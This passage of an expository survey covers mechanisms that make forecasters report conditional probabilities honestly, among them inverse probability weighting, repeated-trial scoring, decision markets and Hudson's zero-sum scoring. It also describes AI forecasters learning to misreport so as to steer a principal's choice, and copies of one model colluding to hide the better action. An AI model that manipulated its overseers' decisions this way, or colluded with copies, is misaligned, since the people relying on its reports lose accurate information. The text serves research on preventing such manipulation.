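The total is −0.4375, and it would be the same if she favoured B. Reporting 0.2 for A was profitable under the max rule. Here it makes B the favourite but lowers the expected reward to −0.5275. She tests the false forecast only one time in ten, but the penalty for the error is then ten times as large.

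The division is necessary. If she drew actions from the same lottery but paid the plain Brier score, an honest report would earn −0.244 and the lie −0.203, so the forecaster would still lie.

She can use any strictly proper score in this way, including a symmetric one, so the reward need not depend on which outcomes she wants. The forecaster doesn't need to know how she chooses. In the earlier example with the 40 percent thresholds and an occasional coin toss, the forecaster gained by reporting 40 percent for both actions. With the division, that report earns −0.47, less than the −0.4375 an honest report earns.

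### Which decision rules allow it

A decision rule has *full support* if every action has some chance of being taken, whatever the forecaster reports. Chen and colleagues look for rewards that make the truth the forecaster's only best report and whose expected value for a given report doesn't depend on the lottery. They prove that such a reward exists if and only if the decision rule has full support. The division above shows that full support is enough. It is also necessary, because if some report gave an action no chance, two forecasters who disagreed only about that action would share a best report. No deterministic rule has a strictly proper reward for the same reason.

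They also describe all the rewards that work. For two outcomes, let *G* be a strictly convex function of the whole list of reported success probabilities, and let *g*ₐ be its slope as *f*ₐ changes. If the principal draws action *a* and observes *y*, she pays

$$G(F)-\sum_b g_b f_b+\frac{g_a\,y}{D_a(F)}.$$

The principal may add an amount that depends on which action she draws, as long as it averages zero over the lottery. On average, the forecaster's payment equals the height, at its true beliefs, of the plane that touches *G* at its report. This is the tangent argument from ordinary forecasting, with one dimension for each action. Frongillo and Kash later derived the same kind of formula from their general theorem and showed that it still holds when the principal accepts only some tables, such as those in whole percentages.

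With a single forecaster, the requirement is slightly weaker, because the reward only has to suit the lottery that the forecaster's own report produces. For example, the proportional rule described earlier never takes an action with a reported chance of zero, but Chen and Kash give a strictly proper reward for it. The forecaster receives twice the sum of all the reported chances if the action succeeds, and pays the sum of their squares whether or not it succeeds. In the earlier example, an honest forecaster expects a reward of 0.3125. If it reports zero for B, the principal always takes A and never tests the lie, but the lie also lowers the payment for success, so the expected reward falls to 0.25.

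Such exceptions are rare. Chen and colleagues prove that for any table that gives an action zero probability, there are tables arbitrarily close to it that give every action a positive probability. They doubt the exceptions have any practical use.

### What the lottery costs

In the example, the principal's chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.475, because one time in ten she takes an action she knows is worse. She can make this drop as small as she likes by taking B less often. If she takes B one time in a thousand, her chance of success is 0.49975. But dividing by that probability multiplies the score for B by a thousand, so an honest forecaster loses 562.5 if she takes B and it succeeds.

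No other formula avoids this, because in the general reward the gap between the payments for success and failure is *g*ₐ/*D*ₐ(*F*). That gap grows without limit as the action's chance shrinks, unless the slope *g*ₐ shrinks too. The principal could scale all the payments down, but the incentive to be accurate would shrink in proportion. If she divided every payment by a thousand, misreporting A by 30 points would lower the forecaster's expected payment by 0.00009 instead of 0.09.

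She can ensure that the forecaster never has to pay her by adding 1 to the Brier score before dividing. An honest forecaster then expects 1.5625, however small B's chance of being chosen. But she now bears the risk herself. If B has a one-in-ten chance of being chosen, and it is chosen and fails, she owes 9.375. Long lists of actions need much larger multipliers. A company that spreads a 10 percent chance evenly over a hundred unfavoured budgets has to multiply the score for each of them by a thousand.

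Large, rare payments also make it less safe to assume that the forecaster is risk-neutral. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) recounts research on how risk-averse forecasters distort their reports under scoring rules designed for risk-neutral ones. Suppose a forecaster values a payment *x* at −e^(−*x*), a standard way to model risk aversion. Under the plain Brier score, it would report about 32 percent for an event that it thinks has a 25 percent chance, because a less extreme forecast narrows the gap between its two possible payments. If the principal multiplies the score by ten, it reports about 45 percent. She could correct for this if she knew the forecaster's attitude to risk, but an error in her estimate of that attitude would matter more than in ordinary forecasting.

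Some actions are too bad to try even rarely. In the hospital where extra care cuts a patient's risk of death from 90 to 10 percent, withholding the care one time in ten would raise the average risk to 18 percent. Withholding it less often would harm fewer patients, but a hospital should not withhold life-saving treatment from anyone just to test a forecaster.

The characterisation by Chen and Kash allows a partial escape. The principal may rule actions out on the strength of the report, provided that the reward doesn't vary with the forecasts for the actions she has ruled out. Suppose she refuses to try anything with a reported chance of success of *t* or less. She draws from the remaining actions and pays

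$$\frac{(f_a-t)\,(2y-f_a-t)}{D_a(F)}.$$

If no action passes the threshold, she does nothing and pays nothing. An honest forecaster expects to earn (*p*ₐ − *t*)² for each action that passes, so it would lose money by hiding a good one. It would also expect to lose money on any action it falsely pushed over the threshold. With a threshold of 30 percent, she would always take A in the example, and inflating the forecast for B to 35 percent would cost the forecaster 0.0075. But all she learns about B is that its chance is no more than 30 percent. The reward is also no longer symmetric, so she again has to specify which outcome she wants.

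### Trusting the lottery

Once the principal knows from an honest report that A is better, she has no reason to take B if the lottery selects it. Chen and colleagues concede that her promise to randomise may not be credible. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) find a similar conflict when an AI agent reports how likely its proposed action is to succeed and also gains if the principal approves it. They prove that whenever she could in principle approve exactly the right proposals, the approval rule that serves her best gives the agent a reason to misreport.

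A forecaster that doubts the principal's promise to randomize may go back to lying. Suppose she says she will take the less promising action 10 percent of the time, and divides that action's score by 10 percent, but the forecaster expects her to take it only 5 percent of the time. An honest report then has an expected reward of −0.358, while reporting about 33 percent for both actions, with B slightly ahead, has an expected reward of −0.344. In this example, lying has the higher expected reward whenever the forecaster thinks the true probability is below about 6.4 percent. To make her promise credible, the principal could let someone else draw the action in public and bind herself to the result. This would also prevent disputes about the probabilities.

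She can read the table before deciding how much chance to give each action, because the probabilities cancel whatever they are, provided she divides by the ones she actually uses. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, note that forecasters need to trust only that every action will have some chance, without knowing the decision rule or how it depends on the reports. This makes the method much more flexible than the asymmetric rule or a sale of shares at a rising price, which both depend on a known decision rule.

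The principal herself has to know exactly how likely she was to choose each option, though. If a committee argues about the table and then votes, nobody can say how likely it was to choose B. Boeken and colleagues observe that an unbiased estimate of the weighted score would also work, but they don't know whether one exists. The committee can avoid the problem by voting first and then rolling a ten-sided die that overrules the vote one time in ten. Given the vote, the winning option is chosen with probability 90 percent and the other with probability 10 percent. The principal then divides the score by the probability of the option that was chosen.

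The die also helps with hidden causes. In the earlier hospital example, a forecaster scored on the treated patients, most of them severely ill, did best by reporting a 36.5 percent risk of death instead of the 22.5 percent that would result from treating everyone. Suppose a die reverses the doctors' decision for one patient in ten. Among the treated patients, those the doctors chose to treat are given a weight of 1/0.9 each, and those they would have left untreated are given a weight of ten each. The weighted group has the same mix of severe and mild cases as the whole hospital, so the forecaster does best by reporting 22.5 percent.

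### Scoring only the avoidable error

Boeken and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require the principal to take actions she considers worse. The forecaster steers her to improve the part of the expected Brier score that reflects how unpredictable the outcome is, −*p*(1 − *p*). If she could remove that term, only the forecast's error would affect the score. She can't do this after one trial, because a single success is consistent with almost any probability, but two trials are enough.

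Suppose she tries the action *n* times after a single report *f*, and a fraction *p̂* of the trials succeed. She charges the forecaster

$$(\hat p-f)^2-\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

The first term is the squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency. On average it exceeds (*p* − *f*)² by *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, because the observed frequency varies by chance. The second term's average is exactly this excess, so the expected charge is (*p* − *f*)². If she tries several actions, she computes a charge for each and averages the charges, weighting each by the number of trials of that action.

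With two trials, the charge is the first trial's error multiplied by the second's, (*y*₁ − *f*)(*y*₂ − *f*). Each error averages *p* − *f*, and because the trials are independent, their product averages (*p* − *f*)². For an honest forecast of 25 percent for B, the charge is 0.5625 if both trials succeed, 0.0625 if both fail, and −0.1875 (a payment to the forecaster) if they differ. The expected charge is zero, and the variation around it doesn't affect a risk-neutral forecaster's incentive.

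Under the max rule, the running example now looks like this:

| Report for A | Report for B | Action taken | Expected Brier score | Expected charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | A | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | B | −0.1875 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | B | −0.255 | 0.068 |

The AI no longer gains by understating A. An honest report always has an expected charge of zero, and no report can do better, so honesty is optimal under any decision rule, even an unannounced one. Boeken and colleagues' impossibility theorem for ordinary scoring rules doesn't apply, because it assumes that the principal scores one outcome at a time.

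But the forecaster doesn't lose by understating A either. The first two reports in the table have the same expected charge, although the second halves the principal's chance of success. So the principal can't be sure she is taking the best action, even though the reward is quasi-strictly proper. A forecaster with even a slight preference for B would understate A.

The principal can break the tie herself by adding a small share of her utility to the forecaster's payment. The expected charge for an honest forecast is the same for every action, so even a tiny share makes the forecaster strictly prefer the best action. She doesn't need to know how far apart the actions' values are, as she would with an accuracy bonus based on a single outcome.

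Without the correction term, she would charge only the squared gap (*p̂* − *f*)². After two trials, an honest forecast would then cost 0.125 on average for A and 0.094 for B, so the forecaster would again prefer B. To check their estimator, Boeken and colleagues simulated data at eleven sample sizes from 2 to 46 trials, using the 40 percent decision rule with a coin toss one time in three. They compared the correct table with one that was 20 points too high for both actions, so the true charges were 0 and 0.04. Their estimator was unbiased, as expected from the algebra. The uncorrected version was biased in small samples, and so was an inverse-probability score that used estimated probabilities of choosing each action, but both biases shrank as the number of trials grew. The simulation tested the formulas on two fixed tables and did not include a forecaster trying to exploit them.

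They also give an estimator for quantities such as temperature or income. It starts with the average distance between the outcomes and random draws from the forecast. It then subtracts half the average distance between pairs of outcomes, which measures how unpredictable the outcomes are, and half the average distance between pairs of draws.

The principal can combine the two remedies. If she randomises over many trials and gives every action some chance of being chosen, the forecaster does best only by reporting the whole table truthfully. The principal doesn't need to know the probabilities or divide by them, so small probabilities don't make the charges very large. She needs at least two trials of an action to score its row, so she usually can't score an action she tries very rarely.

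### Trials that are not independent

Many decisions, such as dismissing a chief executive, allow only one trial. The energy company could build solar plants at several sites, but a cut in subsidies would hurt them all. If two trials tend to succeed or fail together, the product of their errors averages (*p* − *f*)² plus the covariance of their results. If they always have the same result, the charge is the Brier penalty again, and the forecaster has the same reason to mislead as before.

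The forecaster's own ignorance has the same effect. Boeken and colleagues assume that it knows the true probabilities. Suppose instead that it thinks A's success rate is equally likely to be 25 or 75 percent, while it knows that B's is 25 percent. Its honest forecast for A is still 50 percent. But that forecast is off by 25 points whichever rate is correct, so the forecaster expects a charge of 0.0625 if the principal takes A and zero if she takes B. By understating A's success rate so that she takes B, it gains 0.0625, as much as it gained under the plain Brier score. To prevent this, she would have to offer it more than a quarter of her utility rather than a tiny share.

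A new treatment or an untested product is a gamble of this kind, because nobody knows its success rate in advance. Repeated trials therefore stop the forecaster from avoiding actions whose outcomes are random but whose success rate it knows, such as a well-studied treatment that works for half of all patients, but not from avoiding actions it knows little about. Inverse probability weighting avoids this problem because it scores one outcome at a time, so the forecaster's expected score depends only on the overall probability of success it assigns to each action.

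## Several forecasters: decision markets and zero-sum scoring

A principal can also consult several forecasters and let them correct one another. Robin Hanson's decision markets do this by adapting the prediction market, in which traders forecast a single event. In the version of the prediction market most theorists study, the organiser supplies an opening forecast, and each trader in turn may publicly replace the current forecast with its own. Once the outcome is known, a trader receives the score of its own forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced. If the current forecast is a 50 percent chance of rain and a trader who believes 70 percent moves it there, the trader expects to gain 0.04 under the Brier score. A trader who agrees with the current forecast earns nothing. Because a trader can't change the score of the forecast it replaces, a proper scoring rule still maximises its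 expected payment from that trade when it reports its true belief. In total, the organiser pays the last forecast's score minus the opening forecast's, however many traders take part.

Hanson proposed running one such market for each action. The principal takes the action with the best final forecast, settles that action's market in the usual way and voids the others.

### The trader who hides the better option

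Chen and colleagues show what goes wrong when their energy company uses this design. Only one trader is still to come, and it disagrees with the market about solar energy:

| | Market's chance of profit | Last trader's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 |

If the trader only corrects the solar forecast, the company invests in wind and voids the solar market. The trader then earns nothing, because that was the only market it improved. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, solar looks better and the company invests in it. The company's chance of a profit falls from 40 to 33 percent, and the trader is paid for its correction. Chen and colleagues use a quadratic score that doubles every difference in the Brier score, so the trader's expected gain is 2 × (2/3 − 1/3)² = 2/9.

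A lone forecaster paid by the Brier score steers the principal towards an outcome that is easy to predict. This trader steers her towards an action that the market has misjudged, because it profits only where it knows better than the market. The asymmetric rule, which keeps a lone forecaster honest under the max rule, is therefore no help. The *p*² in its expected reward appears both in the trader's own score and in the score subtracted from it, so it cancels. If *f*₀ is the forecast the trader replaces, its expected gain is

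$$(f_0-p)^2-(f-p)^2,$$

exactly as under the Brier score, and the lie about wind earns 1/9.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule solves this problem for a market whose principal follows the max rule. Under any strictly proper rule, a trader expects to gain by correcting a wrong forecast but not by leaving a correct one unchanged. So if the market is right about the best action and too optimistic about another, the last trader gains by understating the forecast for the best action so that the principal takes the other one.

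Choosing the action at random and dividing each score by the chosen action's probability fixes the market's incentives, as it does for a lone forecaster. The trader then expects to gain 2/9 by honestly correcting the solar forecast, and would lose 0.32 by making the false claim about wind.

This makes honest reporting optimal for a trader who considers only its current forecast. A trader who expects to trade again might mislead the others first and profit later by correcting them. Theorists have shown that forecasts in ordinary prediction markets still come to reflect all the traders' information in the long run. Chen and colleagues extend this result to decision markets with random choice, provided that what a trader knows about one action is independent of the other actions. They leave open what happens when the same information bears on several actions, as news about electricity prices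 would bear on both solar and wind.

### Contracts and simulations

Many traders would rather buy and sell contracts than announce probabilities. In an ordinary prediction market, a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens can replace a scoring rule. Chen and colleagues foresaw that this would be harder in decision markets, where the payment has to depend on the probability that the principal takes the action, which nobody knows until trading ends. In *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, Wang (2020) designed contracts that give traders the same expected profit as the corresponding scoring rule, although their actual profit can differ. He also described an insurance scheme that passes the organiser's risk to a risk-neutral third party. Wang and Pfeiffer developed the design further.

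Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated decision markets whose traders learn by trial and error. The principal chooses one of two urns and wants a red one. Two thirds of the balls in a red urn are red, compared with one third in a blue urn. Each trader has private evidence about the urns and sees the previous forecast before submitting its own. It then adjusts its method in whatever direction raises its score.

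When the principal chose at random and weighted the scores accordingly, the traders quickly learned to report accurately. Together they learned as efficiently as a single forecaster with all the evidence. When she always took the urn that looked better, they learned to manipulate the market, but her decisions were often surprisingly good. An incentive to lie therefore doesn't always lead to a bad decision, although a choice between two urns gives little idea of how much manipulation would harm decisions elsewhere.

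### What several experts can be paid for

A principal who won't randomise can give several experts shares in her success. Oesterheld and Conitzer suppose that each expert has a private piece of evidence and that everyone agrees on what any combination of evidence would imply. In one scheme, each expert reports its evidence and recommends an action for every combination of evidence the others might have. It also predicts the others' evidence and the principal's utility. The principal finds each expert's recommendation for the evidence the others actually reported, follows the majority, and pays every expert by a rule that would be proper for a single forecaster. If the others are honest, an expert does best by being honest too.

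They then prove that the principal has little freedom to pay differently. Suppose that, whatever the other experts report, one expert's evidence could support any belief about the actions. Then any scheme with an honest equilibrium that leads to the best action must pay this expert by a proper rule for recommendations. As with a lone forecaster, this means paying in shares, and the principal can elicit only the expected utility of the recommended action.

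The principal therefore has to rule out two familiar features of markets. One is short selling, which lets a trader profit when a price turns out to have been too high. An expert that could profit when the principal's project fails would recommend her worst option, just as a lone forecaster with a negative number of shares would.

The other is paying traders according to how far they move the forecast towards the truth. Suppose an engineer's test could either overturn everything the energy company believed about its options or change nothing. If both results lead the engineer to expect the same utility from the best action, whatever the other experts report, both must earn the engineer the same expected payment. An expert whose evidence proves worthless may also earn a positive reward. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the company could set the size of each expert's stake by what it would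 have paid in advance to learn that expert's evidence. That would encourage experts to gather useful evidence without rewarding them for surprising results.

There are exceptions when one expert can settle a matter beyond dispute. In one example, an expert may know for certain which action is best, and the principal always follows its recommendation. She can then pay a second expert by the ordinary Brier score for predicting the result, because the second expert can't influence her choice.

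### Subtracting the rivals' scores

Hudson uses competition for another purpose. His forecasters all know the same true probabilities, so the principal doesn't need them to pool information. She compares their scores to remove the advantage of predictable outcomes. Let *s* be a symmetric, strictly proper score such as the Brier score. If the principal takes action *a* and observes *y*, forecaster *i* receives

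$$S_i=s(f_{i,a},y)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}s(f_{j,a},y),$$

where *n* is the number of forecasters. This is its own accuracy score minus the average of the others' scores. The rewards always add up to zero.

With two forecasters and the Brier score, forecaster 1 expects

$$(f_{2,a}-p_a)^2-(f_{1,a}-p_a)^2.$$

The term −*p*(1 − *p*), which rewards a lone forecaster for steering the principal toward an action whose outcome is easy to predict, cancels because both forecasts are scored on the same outcome. This leaves only the difference between the two forecasters' errors. Repeated trials remove the same term by estimating it, but here a single trial is enough.

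The principal also needs a way to combine conflicting tables. Hudson's main result uses an optimistic version of the max rule: for each action she believes whichever forecast she likes best, and then she takes the action that looks best. In the running example, where A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with 0.25, the possibilities include:

| Forecaster 1 (A, B) | Forecaster 2 (A, B) | Action taken | Expected score of 1 | Expected score of 2 |
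|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.2, 0.25 | B | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.25 | 0.2, 0.25 | A | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.25 | B | −0.1225 | 0.1225 |

In the first row, both forecasters tell the lie that is profitable for a lone forecaster. Here it earns them nothing, and either could do better by telling the truth about A. The principal would believe the honest forecast because it is the more optimistic one, and she would take A, which would expose the rival's error. If she believed the more pessimistic forecast instead, an honest report of 0.5 would not change her choice, so neither forecaster would gain by telling the truth about A.

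### Why every equilibrium leads to the best action

An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no forecaster can gain by changing only its own. Hudson proves that with two or more forecasters, every equilibrium leads the principal to the action she would choose if she knew the truth.

1. *Every forecaster expects zero in equilibrium.* Whatever action the principal takes, nobody has a higher expected accuracy score than a forecaster who tells the truth about it. A forecaster can therefore always secure an expected reward of at least zero by being honest. The rewards add up to zero, so if nobody expects less than zero, nobody can expect more.
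2. *Nobody makes an action look better than the best action really is.* Suppose somebody did. The principal would take an overrated action, such as B at 0.6. A second forecaster could report the truth about B without changing her choice, because she listens only to the more optimistic forecast. It would then beat the exaggerator and expect a positive reward, which the first step rules out.
3. *Nobody understates the best action.* If one forecaster did, another could report the truth about it. By the second step no other action looks better, so the principal would take the best action, and the honest forecaster would again expect a positive reward.

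So in equilibrium the principal takes A, and both forecasters report 0.5 for it. The combination is quasi-strictly proper. No symmetric score has this property when there is only one forecaster and the principal uses the max rule. The principal needs only a consistent ranking of probability distributions, and the reward formula doesn't depend on that ranking.

Forecasts for rejected actions can be wrong, but those for actions almost as good as the best one must be nearly right. Suppose B's true chance is 45 percent and both forecasters report 30. One of them could raise its report to 51 percent, so that the principal takes B. Its own error would be 6 points and its rival's 15, and it would expect to gain 0.0189. Forecasts for much worse actions can be further off. If B's true chance is 25 percent, both forecasters can report anything below 50 percent, because a rival would have to report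 more than 50 to get B taken, and its own error would then be the larger one. Under the log score, however, a forecaster that calls a possible outcome impossible is always vulnerable, because a rival can get the principal to take that action and expose the forecaster to the risk of an infinite loss.

Hudson also proves that a symmetric score can be quasi-strictly proper for principals with any consistent preferences only if each forecaster receives its accuracy score minus the average of the others' scores, possibly plus an amount that depends only on the others' forecasts. His definition of quasi-strictly proper requires forecasters to prefer honesty about whichever action the principal takes, even outside equilibrium. He concludes that such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident in AI training, so developers would have to build them in deliberately. The theorem doesn't cover shares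 or the asymmetric rule, because neither treats all outcomes alike.

### Other ways to combine the forecasts

A principal who receives two conflicting forecasts may not want to ignore the more pessimistic one. Hudson shows that the principal can average them instead if there are only two forecasters and her preferences satisfy independence, a standard condition that every expected-utility maximiser meets. In the running example, if one forecaster reports 0.2 for A and the other reports 0.5, the average is 0.35, which still exceeds 0.25. She therefore takes A, and the honest forecaster gains.

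With more forecasters, one honest report may not move the average enough to change the decision. Suppose six forecasters all report zero for A and the truth for B. A dissenter who claimed that A is certain to succeed would raise the average for A to only 17 percent, and could lower the average for B only to 21 percent. The principal would still take B, so no forecaster gains by deviating alone. Hudson's preprint notes that this kind of equilibrium disappears if forecasters can act as a group, because five of them could report honestly together and profit at the sixth's expense.

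She could also pick one forecaster at random and take the action that ranks highest in its table. A dissenter among the six would then have a one-in-six chance of getting A tested, which is enough to give it an incentive to report honestly. In equilibrium the best action ranks highest in every table, so she takes it whichever forecaster she picks.

To get a completely honest table, she can adopt a rule of taking an action the forecasters disagree about if there is one, and otherwise taking the action they forecast to be best. If they all give the same false forecast, any one of them can then win by correcting it, because the disagreement gets the action tested. Complete honesty is therefore the only equilibrium, and in it she is certain to take the best action. But if one forecaster is off by even a thousandth of a percentage point about a disastrous action, the rule can require her to take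 it. Under the optimistic and averaging rules, small errors usually do her little harm.

### Randomising only over acceptable actions

A single forecaster generally reports the whole table honestly only if every action has some chance of being chosen. With zero-sum scoring, a principal who wants honest forecasts for several actions can choose at random among them and exclude any action she would never accept. For example, a hospital could randomise between two promising treatments without ever withholding treatment.

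Hudson proves this for an optimistic principal whose lottery satisfies three conditions. Making an action look better must not remove it from the lottery, and making an action look worse must not remove any other action. Changing the forecast for an excluded action must not affect the lottery as long as the action stays excluded. In every equilibrium, the forecasts are then right for every action she might take, and she uses the same lottery she would if she knew the truth.

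She doesn't have to divide by the probabilities, because the forecasters expect zero from every action in the lottery and have no reason to shift its odds. This avoids the enormous payments of inverse probability weighting. But if an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being chosen, the forecasters have only a thousandth of the usual incentive to forecast its outcome accurately.

Hudson's intended use is in AI training. A developer might train a system to propose actions and reward it according to their predicted outcomes, since only one proposal can be carried out. If the predictions favoured actions that are easy to predict, the system would learn to propose those. The developer therefore needs honest forecasts even for actions nobody takes, some of which are too dangerous to try.

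### Searching a long list

Conditional forecasts work only if the principal describes her actions finely enough, which can produce a very long list. Hudson shows that the principal can find the best action without asking about each one. She splits the list in half and asks what will happen if she ends up choosing an action from the first half, and what will happen if she ends up choosing one from the second. She then keeps the half she prefers and repeats, so a list of a thousand actions takes ten comparisons.

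This works because the forecasters can reason backwards from the last round. When only two actions remain, the earlier theorem applies and she takes the better one. In the round before, each pair is as good as its better member, so honest forecasts for the two pairs lead her to the pair containing the best action. The same reasoning extends to longer lists. In the earlier restaurant example, the forecast for the harbour restaurant had no correct value because it changed which dish she ordered. If she plans to ask about the dishes later and choose the best, the correct forecast for the restaurant is the one for its best dish.

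She can sometimes finish in one comparison. She first asks a separate forecaster, paid for accuracy in the ordinary way, which action she will end up choosing, then compares that action with the rest of the list. If the prediction is right, the comparison confirms it and the search ends. Otherwise, the search continues and the forecaster loses its reward.

The method is hard for forecasters because they must predict the result of the whole remaining search to value half a list of actions. A mistake in an early round can also permanently eliminate the best action.

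### Hudson's experiments

To test the idea, Hudson trained small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the context. A separate network with random weights set the true outcome probabilities for each context and action. The simulated principal, whose utilities were randomly generated, combined the forecasts optimistically and chose an action at random, with higher probabilities for actions with higher predicted utility.

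Training adjusts a network in small steps, each in the direction that raises its score. Hudson used the log score and let these steps take account of the forecast's effect on the principal's choice. This gave the networks a direct incentive to manipulate her. He compared three methods:

- *No intervention.* The network was trained on its own accuracy for the action taken.
- *An exact copy.* Hudson subtracted the score of an identical forecast, which the training step treated as fixed.
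- *Two versions.* He used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to produce two slightly different forecasts from the same network. Each version was then trained against the other.

All three cases used dropout, so it couldn't explain the differences between them. Hudson measured accuracy once weighting each action by the principal's chance of taking it and once weighting all eight actions equally. He also tracked the principal's utility.

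Without intervention, accuracy for the actions she took rose higher than under either zero-sum method. Accuracy across all eight actions improved at first and then fell sharply, and her utility stopped rising at about that point. Under both zero-sum methods, the two kinds of accuracy improved together and her utility kept rising to a higher level. Hudson reports that the differences from the untreated network were statistically significant.

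He also explains why manipulation reinforced itself. Once the network's forecast for an action was badly wrong, the network had a stronger incentive to steer the principal away from that action. It also had less incentive to correct the forecast, because a correction might lead her to take the action and expose any remaining error.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. He retrained some with the two zero-sum methods. For others he removed the incentive directly, by leaving the forecast's effect on the principal's choice out of the training steps, which resembles training on historical data. Training with an exact copy worked about as well as direct removal. Training with two versions reduced manipulation faster and further than either and gave the principal more utility, though only its advantage over direct removal was statistically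 significant.

The reason for this advantage is uncertain. In the published paper, Hudson suggests that small differences between the two versions give the more accurate one an incentive to get a neglected action chosen, which frees training that has become stuck. In the preprint, he suggested that the principal took a wider range of actions during training.

The main results barely changed when he averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score, let the principal choose only among actions with above-median utility, compared more than two forecasts, or trained the networks on historical data first.

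How much does this add to the theorem? For the exact copy, some simple algebra predicts the result. Let *D*ₐ be the chance of action *a*, and let *V*ₐ and *W*ₐ be the expected accuracy scores of the network and its copy for that action. The network's expected reward is the sum of *D*ₐ(*V*ₐ − *W*ₐ) over all the actions. If a small change in the network changes *D*ₐ by d*D*ₐ and *V*ₐ by d*V*ₐ, the reward changes by

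$$\sum_a \bigl[(V_a-W_a)\,dD_a+D_a\,dV_a\bigr].$$

The first term, the incentive to influence the choice, is zero because the two forecasts are identical. That leaves ordinary training for accuracy, which is why the exact copy behaved like direct removal. The experiment with two versions is more informative because their forecasts differ. But both versions come from one network and have nearly the same information, so the experiment is weak evidence about forecasters developed separately.

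### When the forecasters disagree

The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Suppose instead that forecaster 1 knows them, while forecaster 2 is right about A but believes B succeeds 60 percent of the time. Under the optimistic rule, the principal believes forecaster 2 and takes B. Forecaster 1 told her that B had only a 25 percent chance, and it earns 0.1225 when she ignores the warning.

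If the principal averaged the forecasts, the warning would affect her decision. When forecaster 1 is honest, the averages are 0.5 for A and 0.425 for B, so she takes A and forecaster 1 earns nothing. If it instead reports 0.3 for A, the average for A falls to 0.4, so she takes B and forecaster 1 earns 0.1225. The last trader in the solar and wind example has the same incentive. Zero-sum scoring removes the incentive to favor actions with predictable outcomes, but a forecaster still gains when the principal takes an action that its rival has misjudged.

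The assumption also explains why Hudson's scheme is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem, which requires payment in shares. Their theorem applies when one expert's evidence could still support any belief after the others have reported. If all the experts know the same probabilities, one honest report reveals them, so another expert's evidence can't support a different belief and the theorem doesn't apply.

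Hudson lists relaxing this assumption as a goal for further work. He hopes that similar AI systems will hold similar beliefs, and that competition in training will close small gaps between them. A forecaster would also have to guess where its rival is wrong to exploit the error. But he doubts that any scoring and decision rules can ensure honest reports when forecasters have private information. If the principal takes an action partly because another forecaster reported good news about it, her choice reveals some of that news. Each forecaster then has a reason to report what it would believe if she chose the action, which may differ from what it believes now.

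He conjectures that forecasters who repeatedly report in public would converge on the beliefs they would hold if they pooled their information. The difficulty is that a forecaster, like a trader who returns to a market, might mislead its rivals early to profit from their mistakes later.

### Equilibrium, collusion and copies

Even with shared beliefs, the theorem describes only equilibria. Honest reporting by everyone is always an equilibrium, and an obvious one to settle on. But forecasters who are still learning may not have reached an equilibrium, and the optimistic rule then exposes the principal to their mistakes. If she compares a hundred actions, she will tend to pick one that some forecaster has overrated by accident.

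Collusion can't raise the forecasters' total reward, because the total is always zero. A group also can't expect to take money from an honest outsider who knows the true probabilities, since that outsider's expected reward is never below zero. But two forecasters who both report 0.2 for A earn the same as two honest ones, so they could hide the better action without losing anything. The only obstacle is that each could earn 0.09 by betraying the other. Someone who wanted the principal to take B could remove this temptation by promising each forecaster more than 0.09 if she does. The theorem must therefore assume that the forecasters can't make binding agreements or accept side payments.

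Using two copies of one AI model as rivals would ensure that their beliefs match, but a copy might reason that the other will report whatever it reports. Both would then score zero whatever table they reported, so neither would have a reason to report the true one. The proof of honesty assumes that one forecaster can change its report while the other's stays fixed. It therefore applies only if each copy treats the other's report as given, as *causal decision theory* recommends, because that theory evaluates a choice only by what it causes. Hudson regards ensuring that AI models reason this way as an open problem.

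In Hudson's experiments, the training procedure holds the rival's forecast fixed. A model that deliberates about its twin after training might not treat the twin's forecast as fixed. Small random changes to each copy's input would make their reports match less closely, but Hudson worries that a small change might sometimes have a large effect on a forecast, and that the copies would account for this.

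### Is it a decision market without a subsidy?

Oesterheld, who commented on early versions of the scheme, sees it as Hanson's decision market with two changes. First, the principal doesn't subsidise trading. In the solar and wind example, the trader profited by improving on a forecast already in the market. If the principal supplies that opening forecast, it may be worse for some actions than for others, which gives traders a reason to prefer the actions with worse forecasts. Without a subsidy, forecasters can win only from one another, and those with the same beliefs have nothing to win.

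The second change is that the principal follows the most optimistic trader instead of the average opinion. If the principal follows the average, a trader may be able to prevent the best action from being tried by claiming it would be disastrous, so nobody ever tests the claim. Oesterheld compares the optimistic rule to auctioning the right to decide. The highest bidder chooses the action and receives a payment in proportion to the principal's utility, so the most optimistic bidder's payment depends on how well its chosen action turns out.

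Hudson accepts the similarity but notes that traders in a decision market act in turn, so later ones can learn from earlier ones. In his scheme, the forecasters report at the same time, as if one set the prices while the other decided what to buy and sell. This prevents a forecaster from waiting for a rival's mistake and then steering the principal towards it. It also gives up the main attraction of a market, which is that it can combine what different traders know.

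### Could the forecasters divide the work?

Oesterheld's other objection is that if two forecasters share the same beliefs, the principal has a simpler option. She can ask the first to recommend an action, paying it a share of her utility, and then ask the second to predict the result of that action, paying it by an ordinary proper score. In the running example, the first recommends A, as a lone forecaster with a share would. The second can't influence the choice, so it does best by reporting 0.5. With more than two outcomes, it would report the full distribution. The principal can't give a lone forecaster a strict incentive to do that and also recommend honestly.

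This arrangement works even if the forecasters disagree, because each does its best according to its own beliefs. But the first has to make its recommendation before the second supplies a table. Otherwise, the second would again have a reason to steer the choice towards a predictable action.

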